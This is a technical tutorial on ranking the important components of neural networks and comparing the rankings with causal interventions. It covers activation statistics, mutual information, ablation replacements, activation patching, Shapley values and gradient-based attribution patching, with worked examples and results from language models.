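# Finding the important components of a neural network with gradients, activation statistics and mutual information

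## What the three kinds of signal measure

An artificial neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program performs well, but nobody writes down what each part of the network is for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. One of their most common tasks is to find which parts matter for a given behavior, such as a language model making a verb agree with its subject or an image classifier recognizing a boat.

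The direct way to test whether a part of a network is important is to alter it and see what happens to the output. Doing this for thousands or millions of parts takes a lot of computation, so analysts usually rank the parts first by a quantity that is easier to compute, then alter only those near the top. These quantities fall into three families: statistics of how active a part is, estimates of the information it carries, and gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to it. We call any such quantity a *signal*, and any part that an analyst can score or alter separately a *component*.

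### The parts of a network

The smallest component in common use is the neuron. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, write its output as

t = σ(b + Σ wₚtₚ)

where the tₚ are the outputs of the neurons that feed into it, the wₚ are weights, b is a constant offset and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. A popular choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The number that comes out on a particular input is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a *layer*, and each layer passes its activations on to the next.

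Language models today mostly use a design called the transformer, which has a few more parts. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token position, the *residual stream*. Every layer adds to that list:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Researchers say that a component "reads from" the stream when it takes the stream as input, and "writes to" the stream when it adds something to it. The attention part consists of several *attention heads* that run in parallel. Each head compares positions, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted mixture of information from other positions to the current one. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately. It expands the stream into a wider layer of neurons, applies the nonlinear function and projects the result back. In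 GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, the stream has 768 numbers per token and each attention layer has 12 heads of size 64, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024).

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's initial encoding plus the contributions of all the components so far. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as the property that makes it possible to discuss components one at a time. Transformers complicate this by also rescaling the stream at each layer by an amount that depends on everything in it, but for a fixed input one can mostly fold the rescaling into the neighboring weights. The neurons within an MLP also contribute additively. *Weight Patching* (2026) gives a single neuron's contribution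 as its activation multiplied by its row of the MLP's output weights.

The *gradient* of a number with respect to an activation is the rate at which that number would change if the activation moved slightly and the rest of the network responded as usual. Analysts often use the difference between the model's raw scores for a right and a wrong answer as the number. A forward pass computes the activations from input to output. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from output to input to compute the gradients for all the activations together.

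People call this backward movement "gradient flow", and that is the sense relevant to ranking components. Optimization theorists also use the phrase for the limit of training as the step size approaches zero, where the weights θ follow dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) for a training loss L. That equation describes how the weights change during training, not how important each component of a finished network is.

### What a ranking saves

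Barez and colleagues define the causal importance of a component on an input as a difference between two runs:

importance = M(normal run) − M(run with the component's activation replaced)

Here M is the chosen output measure, and the replacement may be zero, an average, or the activation from a different input. Each component needs its own replacement run on every input. The survey compares two methods for scoring the connections between components. ACDC intervenes on the connections and needs a forward pass for each one it tests. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to score all the connections with two forward passes and one backward pass.

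In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-based signal to score every MLP neuron in six language models, of 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. For each task, they replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons together and measured accuracy on each of the other tasks. This meant testing 2,070 pairs of tasks per model, which is a lot of work but feasible. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain (both linguistic, for instance) and 2.5% when they did not.

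So the shortlist contained neurons that mattered. Han and colleagues note that the score only approximates a neuron's causal role and does not test it. The group intervention also does not show that every neuron in the top 0.1% contributed, or that the ranking missed no important neurons below that cutoff.

### Variation, information and sensitivity

Activation statistics show whether a component's activation varies with some variable, mutual information measures whether it carries information about that variable, and gradients show whether the output would change if the activation moved slightly. Analysts usually want to know what happens when they actually alter the component, which is a separate question.

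Activation statistics describe how a neuron's activation varies. They include its average, its variance, and its class selectivity, meaning how much more strongly the neuron responds to its preferred class of input than to the others. These statistics are easy to collect but also easy to over-interpret. Amjad and colleagues point out that a neuron may track a feature of the input that varies a lot but is irrelevant to the task.

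Mutual information is an attempt to do better, by asking about variation that goes together with something the analyst cares about. It is built on entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The result is in bits; the natural logarithm gives nats instead, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. The mutual information between X and Y is the average reduction in uncertainty about X that comes from learning Y:

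I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, after one has learned Y.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose a sensor reports each toss as heads or tails and gets one in ten wrong. The uncertainty left after a report is the entropy of a 90/10 gamble, 0.469 bits, so the sensor carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the coin. A sensor that was always right would carry the full bit, and so would one that was always wrong, since its user could reverse the reports. A second fair coin, tossed separately, has as much entropy as the first but carries 0 bits about it.

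Mutual information becomes a score for components when a label replaces the coin and a neuron's activation replaces the sensor. Activations are continuous, so researchers have to estimate the probabilities. Amjad and colleagues simplified this by mostly recording only whether a ReLU neuron was active. The score depends on the set of inputs as well as the neuron. If every input in a dataset has the same label, the label has no entropy and no neuron can carry information about it.

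Analysts can compute mutual information without changing the network. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, call such measures observational, in contrast to interventional measures, which require the ability to change the system. They also require the analyst to specify a message that the information is about, because measures of influence alone don't directly show what the influence concerns. Gradients share this limitation, since a large gradient at an attention head shows that the output is sensitive to the head but not what the head's activation encodes.

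Of these signals, only entropy and mutual information are information-theoretic quantities. A gradient is a derivative, and the usual selectivity index compares averages, though Amjad and colleagues construct an information-theoretic variant of it. The three families belong together because analysts use all of them to guess where an intervention will have an effect.

### A neuron that nothing reads

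An example shows how the questions differ. Suppose half the inputs are labeled 0 and the other half 1. An MLP neuron's activation a equals the label on every input, but its outgoing weights w, the row that carries its activation into the residual stream, are all zero.

The neuron's activation a averages 1 on one class and 0 on the other, and its variance is 0.25, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1. A ranking by selectivity would place the neuron at the top. Its mutual information with the label is 1 bit, which is all the information the label contains. But the neuron affects the output only through the product a·w, and w is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a is w multiplied by the gradient with respect to the stream, so it is also zero. If an analyst replaces a with any other value ã, the stream changes by (ã − a)·w, which is zero, so the output stays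 exactly the same.

The example uses exact zeros for simplicity, but a milder version of the problem occurs in practice, when later computation makes little or no use of information that is present. Barez and colleagues note that a representation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses, and the residual stream makes this likely, because whatever a component adds stays there unless a later one cancels it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied a language model that had to infer how expert its conversation partner was. A probe (a small classifier trained on activations) recovered the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but interventions there had no effect, and effects began only near layer 36. The evidence comes from one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers are tentative, though the gap between them is wide.

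*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a transformer between the layer where quantities are easiest to decode and the layer on which the output most depends. Quotient-like quantities at one input position were easiest to decode around layer 2. When the experimenters blocked the output from reading that position at layers 2 to 9, accuracy was still 91.04%. When they also blocked it at layer 1, where attention reads the state left by layer 0, accuracy fell to 35.06%.

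*From Representation to Readout* (2026) measures the gap between the information present in a layer and the information the model uses. It compares how well a trained probe predicts the next token from a layer with how well the model's own output weights do so from the same layer, and treats the second figure as the information "used". That term seems too strong, because the model normally applies those weights only after its last layer. Barez and colleagues warn that earlier layers may hold information in a different format. The output weights could therefore predict poorly from layer 10 because layer 11 has not yet converted the information into a format they can read.

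In the example of the unread neuron, the gradient is right and mutual information is wrong, but the gradient can miss the effect of a larger change. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, a − 1) and a is currently 0.5. The gradient is zero because a small nudge leaves the later neuron switched off, but raising a to 3 changes its output from 0 to 2. Mutual information can also understate a component's importance. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, consider three binary sources and a target. If all three copy the target, each carries all the information about it, so losing any one of them loses no information. If the target is instead the exclusive-or of the three (1 when an odd number of them are 1), each alone carries 0 bits about the target, but it can't be determined without all three.

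An intervention shows whether the output depends on a component, but it may not show what the component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role because several accounts of what a component does may predict the same drop in performance when it is removed.

### Comparing a signal with causal importance

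To find out whether a signal is any good, researchers compute it for a set of components, intervene on the same components, and compare the two lists. The choice of comparison can change the verdict. Here are invented figures for five attention heads:

| Head | Effect of ablation | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 4 |

*Pearson correlation* divides the covariance of the two columns by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Here it is 0.96, but nearly all of that comes from head A.

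*Rank correlation* uses only the order of the values and ignores their sizes. Spearman's coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, which is exactly 0 for these heads. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs of heads that come in the same order in both columns, minus the number that come in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The four pairs that include A come in the same order and the other six come in opposite orders, so the coefficient is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2.

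*Top-k overlap* compares only the top k components in each ranking. The two heads with the largest effects are A and B, while the signal ranks A and E highest, so the overlap is 50%. Some researchers instead report the Jaccard index, the number of components in both lists divided by the number in either, which here is 1/3. Both measures have to be compared with chance. Two heads drawn at random from five would match 40% of the true top two on average, so 50% is a poor score. For a shortlist of 0.1% of a model's neurons, the chance level is 0.1%, and an overlap of 50% would be remarkable.

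Top-k overlap is probably the most useful figure for someone who plans to test the shortlist anyway. Most components in a large network do very little, so a rank correlation over all of them mainly reflects how the signal orders the negligible ones. Someone who wants to use the score in place of the intervention needs more than a correlation, since a score that is always double the true effect correlates with it perfectly. Barez and colleagues propose using the average absolute difference between score and effect for this. Their agreement measure correlates score with effect across inputs for a single component, whereas a ranking needs agreement across components. A signal could have either kind of agreement without the other.

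How closely a signal matches the effects of an intervention also depends on the intervention. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) removed filters, the counterparts of neurons in an image network, one by one. Raw activations had a Pearson correlation of 0.07 with the resulting effects, and gradient multiplied by activation had 0.92. The paper discounts the higher correlation because removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient in one coarse step, so a gradient-based score was bound to give similar results.

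## Choosing the causal measurement that a signal should predict

Before computing a signal, an analyst has to decide what it should predict. To measure an attention head's importance as a number, the analyst must choose the output measure, the inputs, the value that replaces the head's activation, and whether other components change at the same time. The components of one network can rank differently under different choices.

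### What to put in a component's place

Every ablation has to replace a component's activation with some value, because the network can't run with the activation missing. *Zero ablation* sets it to zero. *Mean ablation* sets it to the component's average activation over a set of inputs. *Resample ablation* sets it to the component's activation on a different input, drawn at random.

The measured importance of a component can depend on what replaces its activation. Suppose the activation is 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the other half, the model's output equals the activation, and the analyst measures the average squared change in the output. Zero ablation gives (16 + 36)/2 = 26. Mean ablation replaces the activation with 5, which is always off by 1, and gives 1. Resampling picks the right value half the time and is off by 2 otherwise, which gives (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

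Most of the 26 comes from removing the constant 5. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) also splits a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The study still chose zero ablation, because the versions of mean ablation it tried barely separated the groups of heads.

The choice between zero and mean ablation hardly matters if the average activation is close to zero, which is easy to check beforehand. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the loss of grammatical accuracy under the two methods. The Pearson correlation between them was 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose average activations were tiny, 0.766 in Gemma, and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language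 Models* (2026) also found that the two methods nearly agreed in Llama-3.1-8B. Knocking out five heads lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation.

An average can also be a value that the component never takes, like the 5 in the example. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, cites this kind of argument for patching in real activations, because zeros and averages both push the network too far from states it can reach. But a real activation from another input also brings information about that input into the network.

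Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the component knew about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which may make later layers treat the input as a different one, or give them a combination of activations that they never met in training. An analyst who wants to know how much the model needs the component's information is interested in deletion only. To keep spoofing small, Li and Janson replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

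a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(output with the component set to a, normal output)

where L is a loss and the average runs over the inputs of the task. No other replacement that ignores the input can give a smaller effect. If the replacement is random, its average damage is an average over constants, and each of those constants does at least as much damage as a*. In the example above a* is 5, the same as the mean, but only because the loss is squared error and the output follows the activation directly. In a real network Li and Janson have to search for a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

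They tested this on *indirect object identification* (IOI), a small task used in much of the literature. The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". For the median attention head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation and 17.7% of the effect of resampling. So by their account, nearly nine-tenths of the effect that zero ablation measured for a typical component was spoofing.

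The ranking changed too. Li and Janson compared each method with *counterfactual ablation*, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with other names in it:

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.907 |

A signal that reproduced the counterfactual ranking exactly would have a rank correlation of only 0.590 with the effects of zero ablation. Someone who tested it against zero ablation alone might well discard it.

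Counterfactual ablation is just another intervention, so the table doesn't show that optimal ablation is right. Optimal ablation also has a weakness on narrow tasks. If every prompt has the same answer, a constant can supply it, so a component that computes the answer from the prompt will look useless.

The replacement value matters most when the analyst replaces nearly the whole network. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), replacing only the identified components with zeros, averages or resampled values gave results within seven points of each other. When the experimenters kept those components and replaced the rest of the network, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. The prediction survived more often with zeros partly because they also eliminated the effect of components that normally oppose it.

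### Activation patching and its two directions

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from a matched prompt instead of a general-purpose value. In an example from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The analyst runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt. A third run repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the stored one. If the output moves back toward "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer.

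Zhang and Nanda's preferred output measure is the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one. They rescale the effect so that different prompts are comparable:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

It is 1 when the patch restores the clean behavior completely and 0 when the patch does nothing.

The analyst can also patch a corrupted activation into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this *noising*, and calls patching a clean activation into the corrupted run *denoising*. The two directions can find different components. Denoising misses components that only work jointly. Suppose a component C is active only if A and B both are, and all three are active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one. Restoring A in the corrupted run leaves C inactive, because B is still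 inactive, whereas corrupting A in the clean run switches C off. Noising misses components that have a substitute. If C instead needs only one of A and B, restoring A switches C on, but corrupting A has no effect on C because B keeps it active.

Zhang and Nanda tested only the clean-into-corrupted direction, but they compared two ways of making the corrupted prompt. *Gaussian noise* adds large random numbers to the model's encoding of the key words. *Symmetric token replacement* swaps those words for similar ones, as in the Colosseum example. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in MLP importance around layer 16. The peak hardly stood out under token replacement, and was two to five times as high with noise.

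On IOI they could compare the results with a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that earlier researchers had proposed as the mechanism for the task. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the average. The table gives their counts for the main groups of heads in the circuit, with the probability of the right name as the output measure:

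| Group of heads | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method found a different set of six of the 13 heads. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing information. The *name movers*, which copy the right name to the output, normally give that name 0.58 of their attention. Under noise they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, recovered the full logit difference after token replacement (1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). These results are a good reason to prefer token replacement where a matched prompt exists, though Zhang and Nanda call the evidence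 tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave the sharper peaks.

The choice of output measure can also hide components. *Negative name movers* are heads that lower the score of the right name, so restoring one should reduce that name's probability. After token replacement, the probability averaged only 0.03, so it could fall by at most that much, and the detection threshold was a fall of 0.027. One of the two heads caused a fall of 0.022 and was missed. Measuring the logit difference, which can fall below zero, revealed both heads.

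Even the choice of which word to corrupt changed which components patching found. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they altered the second mention of the subject ("John gave"), but almost every method found all three when they altered the two names at the start of the sentence. Corrupting a prompt removes a particular piece of information, and patching can only find the components that handle that information.

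### Redundancy and compensation

So far each intervention has changed one component and left the others to respond. Suppose two units always have the same activation, 1, and a later unit outputs the larger of the two. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged because the later unit needs only one of them, but removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. If the later unit added the two activations instead, removing one would halve the output, even though the two units would still be identical.

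A ranking by single ablation puts both units at the bottom, and so does any signal that predicts single ablation perfectly. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that common tests of explanations assume that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present, an assumption that often fails in neural networks.

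Other components may also change what they do after an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which encourages a network to develop backups by switching off random parts of it during training.

Researchers measure this self-repair by comparing the amount a head adds directly to the score of the right token with the amount that score falls when they ablate the head. Without compensation, the two amounts are equal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that for many heads, especially in later layers, the score fell by less than the head's direct contribution. Some of these heads were in the last layer, with no attention or MLP layer after them, so the final rescaling of the residual stream is a likely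 cause. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small accounted for 39% of the compensation on IOI after the three name movers were ablated.

When many components can partly substitute for one another, ablating them one at a time may not reveal any important ones. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the main object in a picture and blocked the flow of image information through one head at a time. In 80% of cases, no head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference, even though the model clearly gets its answer from the image through its attention heads.

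*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) shows how much a group can matter even when its best-known members seem unimportant. Wang studied *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. Each model was given a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The *induction gain* is the average prediction loss on the first block minus that on the second, so it measures how much the model benefits from copying.

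Wang found the groups from the weights alone. For every pair of heads in different layers, the study computed a coupling coefficient

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where W is the matrix through which the earlier head writes to the residual stream, R is a matrix through which the later head reads from it, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. C is high when the later head reads the directions that the earlier one writes. Wang kept the pairs whose coupling was exceptional for their type of connection and distance in layers, with a cutoff that allows about 5% false discoveries. In GPT-2 small this left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. The Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them, then divided the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the heads that Wang had picked out as induction heads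 by their attention patterns.

Wang then fixed the heads' activations at their averages and measured the share of the induction gain that disappeared. Each control figure is the median for five random sets of heads, each the same size as the community. Layer-matched sets also have the same number of heads in each layer as the community, while size-matched sets are drawn only from heads outside it.

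| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Layer-matched control | Size-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
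| Pythia 2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The results for the two smaller GPT-2 models are convincing because ablating random sets of heads had almost no effect. The GPT-Neo result is not useful evidence, since ablating random heads did nearly as much damage as ablating the community, and Wang sets it aside. In Pythia 2.8B, the community takes up so much of the model that the layer-matched sets had to include 222 of the community's heads, so only the size-matched control is informative. In GPT-2 large, the ablation also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which suggests general damage.

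Wang interprets the very small effects in GPT-2 medium and large, 4.7% and 3.6%, as compensation. The reason may be simpler, since five heads are a much smaller share of a larger model and the ablation may have left other induction heads active. Either way, an analyst who ablated the five most obvious heads in GPT-2 medium would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

The breakdown for GPT-2 small is clearer evidence of substitution. Apart from the five induction heads, the community has 25 members, one of which is a head that attends to the previous token. Ablating that head alone removed 1.9% of the gain, ablating the other 24 members removed 13.5%, and ablating all 25 removed 72.9%. Some of the 24 seem able to stand in for the previous-token head, and vice versa.

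### Shapley values

Testing every group would settle the matter, but a network with n components has 2ⁿ possible groups. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small that is about 2 × 10⁴³. The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, summarizes all of these tests in one number per component. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to image networks. Let N be the set of components and V(S) the network's performance when only the components in S are intact. The Shapley value of component i is

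φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. In words, it is the average improvement from adding i, first over all sets of a given size and then over all sizes. The values of all the components add up to the difference between the full network's performance and that of a network with everything ablated.

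For the two identical units, performance is 0 with neither and 1 with either or both. Adding the first unit raises performance by 1 if the second is absent and by 0 if it is present, so the first unit's Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The second unit also gets 0.5, whereas single ablation gave both units 0.

But suppose the network needs both units and scores 0 with only one. Adding either unit raises the score by 0 when the other is absent and by 1 when it is present, so each again has a Shapley value of 0.5. Single ablation gives each a value of 1. A nonzero Shapley value shows that a component matters when added to some group of components, but it can't distinguish a component that has a substitute from one that needs a partner, so it is worth reporting alongside single ablation.

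Nobody computes the full sum for a large network. Ghorbani and Zou removed the components one at a time in a random order, recorded each change in performance, and averaged over many orders. To save computation, they stopped removing components from an order once the network had practically ceased to work, and they kept sampling only the components whose estimates were too uncertain to place in or out of the top 100. On a network with 2,976 filters, most filters then needed fewer than 10,000 samples each instead of about 100,000, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the slower estimate.

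In the experiments on Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, removing a filter meant replacing its output with an average. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. In tests on single classes such as "zebra", removing the filters with the highest Shapley values did more damage than removing those that ranked highest under single ablation.

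*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) estimated Shapley values for the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that sends each token to only a few of its MLP blocks, called experts. It scored the experts on arithmetic and tested the model on GSM8K. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced accuracy to zero.

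Shapley values give every group size equal weight, so about half of the average comes from networks with more than half of their components missing. We may learn little about the intact network from these networks, and their behavior depends heavily on the value used to replace the missing components.

Kim and colleagues used a simpler method that also removes heads in groups. They ablated many random sets of heads, fitted a linear regression to predict the output from which heads were intact, and used each head's coefficient as its score. The regression explained more than 77% of the variance on average in each of the ten models they tested. Recovering most of the output took fewer heads when they were ranked by these scores than when they were ranked by single ablation.

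### Matching the signal to the intervention

Different interventions sometimes give the same answer. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranked first for factual recall whether its activations were replaced with those from a matched prompt, zeros or averages. This agreement is unsurprising, because the layer strongly affects GPT-2's output on any task. Across a wider set of components, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient methods that did well when the replacement came from a matched input did much worse when it was zero.

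The arithmetic of a gradient explains why. A gradient is only a rate, so a prediction also needs the size of the change:

predicted effect = (replacement − current activation) × gradient

Suppose a component's activation is 5 on the clean prompt and 6 on the corrupted one, and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation is 2 on the clean prompt. The predicted change in the logit difference is (6 − 5) × 2 = 2 for patching the corrupted value into the clean run, and (0 − 5) × 2 = −10 for zero ablation on the clean prompt. The activation and the gradient will both be different on other text. To predict the effect of patching the clean value into the corrupted run, the analyst needs the gradient from the corrupted run.

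A gradient taken on one run of a clean/corrupted pair predicts the effect of patching activations from the other run into that one. It does not predict the effect of zero ablation on other text. To predict that, an analyst should compute the gradient on that text and multiply it by the change that would bring the activation to zero. An analyst who cares about groups of components should test the signal against interventions on groups.

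## Scoring components with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate component. Patching them all would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a single pair of prompts. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass.

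### Attribution patching step by step

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced the method as a quick approximation to activation patching. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an output measure M that is a single number, such as the logit difference.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations a.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store the activations a′. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.
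4. Run one backward pass from M on the clean run and store the gradient ∂M/∂a for every activation. Training uses the same kind of pass to get gradients for the weights, but here the analyst keeps the gradients for the activations.
5. Score each component by

score = Σ (a′ − a)·∂M/∂a

A head's output is a list of numbers, so the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum then adds these values across token positions. An analyst can skip that sum and keep one score per position to see where in the prompt a component matters.

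The score estimates how much patching the corrupted activation into the clean run would change M. A negative score therefore means that the component supports the clean answer. Nanda instead estimates the effect of patching the clean activation into the corrupted run, using the gradient from the corrupted run and the difference a − a′.

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, and patching each one at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda therefore estimates that the procedure reduces compute by a factor of 30,000.

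The formula comes from a Taylor expansion. Hold the prompt fixed and treat M as a function of one component's activation, with the later layers responding as usual. Then

M(a′) = M(a) + (a′ − a)·∂M/∂a + ½(a′ − a)ᵀH(a′ − a) + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps the first-order term and drops the rest. Halving the change in activation halves that term but cuts the second-order term to a quarter, so the estimate is best for small changes. Both Nanda and Kramár and colleagues trust it more for single heads and neurons than for whole layers.

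The gradient estimate is also more accurate when M is close to linear in the activations. Unlike a probability, the logit difference is linear in the model's final scores. Kramár and colleagues use an MLP neuron's activation after the nonlinear function. Patching before or after that function has the same effect, but the gradient estimate is more accurate with the later activation because it doesn't have to approximate the function.

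Nanda points out that linearity also makes the scores easy to combine. The scores of the heads in one attention layer add up to the score of the layer's output, and a head's scores at different positions add up to its total. Scores from different layers don't add up like this. If an early head affects the output through a later one, the early head's gradient already includes that route, so adding the later head's score would count the route twice.

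### Why the size of the change matters

Suppose an output measure depends on two units, A and B:

M = 3a + 0.5b

On the clean prompt a is 5 and b is 1. On the corrupted prompt a is 5.1 and b is 5. The three simplest gradient scores give these results:

| Score | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × difference | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 |
| Gradient × activation | 3 × 5 = 15 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

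The raw gradient ranks A first, because a small change to A moves M six times as much as an equal change to B. But A hardly differs between the two prompts, so patching it changes M by only 0.3, while patching B changes M by 2.0. Multiplying each component's gradient by its difference between the prompts gives both effects exactly, because M is linear here.

*Gradient times activation* is the estimate for zero ablation, with the sign reversed so that it gives the drop in M. In the example, ablating A actually lowers M by 15, and ablating B lowers it by only 0.5. This score needs no corrupted prompt, so it is convenient for ordinary text. As with zero ablation itself, most of A's 15 comes from a constant that both prompts share.

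A ranking by raw gradient can also change when the network's function doesn't. Suppose we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and offset by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The network still computes exactly the same function, but the neuron's activation is ten times as large and its gradient is a tenth as large, so a ranking by gradient norm would move the neuron down the list. Activation times gradient and weight times gradient both stay the same.

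Published formulas don't always make clear whether the gradient is multiplied by the activation itself or by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses attribution scores to choose where to edit a model's knowledge, writes the score as activation times gradient. Taken literally, that formula estimates the effect of zero ablation.

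### Scoring connections

A head may matter because of what it sends to one particular later head. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) scores each such connection separately. Since components add their outputs to the residual stream, the input to a later component v is a sum of the outputs of all the earlier ones. Changing what v receives from an earlier component u, while everything else still receives u's clean output, changes M by approximately

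score(u → v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ)·∂M/∂(input of v)

A connection's score uses the difference at the sender and the gradient at the receiver. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small when the components are attention heads and MLPs, and the same three passes are enough to score them all. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses these scores to find circuits by sorting the connections by absolute score and keeping the top k.

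A component's attribution score is the sum of the scores of all its outgoing connections, including its direct connection to the output. A component can therefore have a small score because large effects cancel. Suppose u's output changes by 2, and the gradients at the two components that read it are 0.6 and −0.5. The connections score 1.2 and −1.0, so u scores only 0.2. This is a fair estimate of the effect of changing u's output for both components at once, but it doesn't show that u does nothing.

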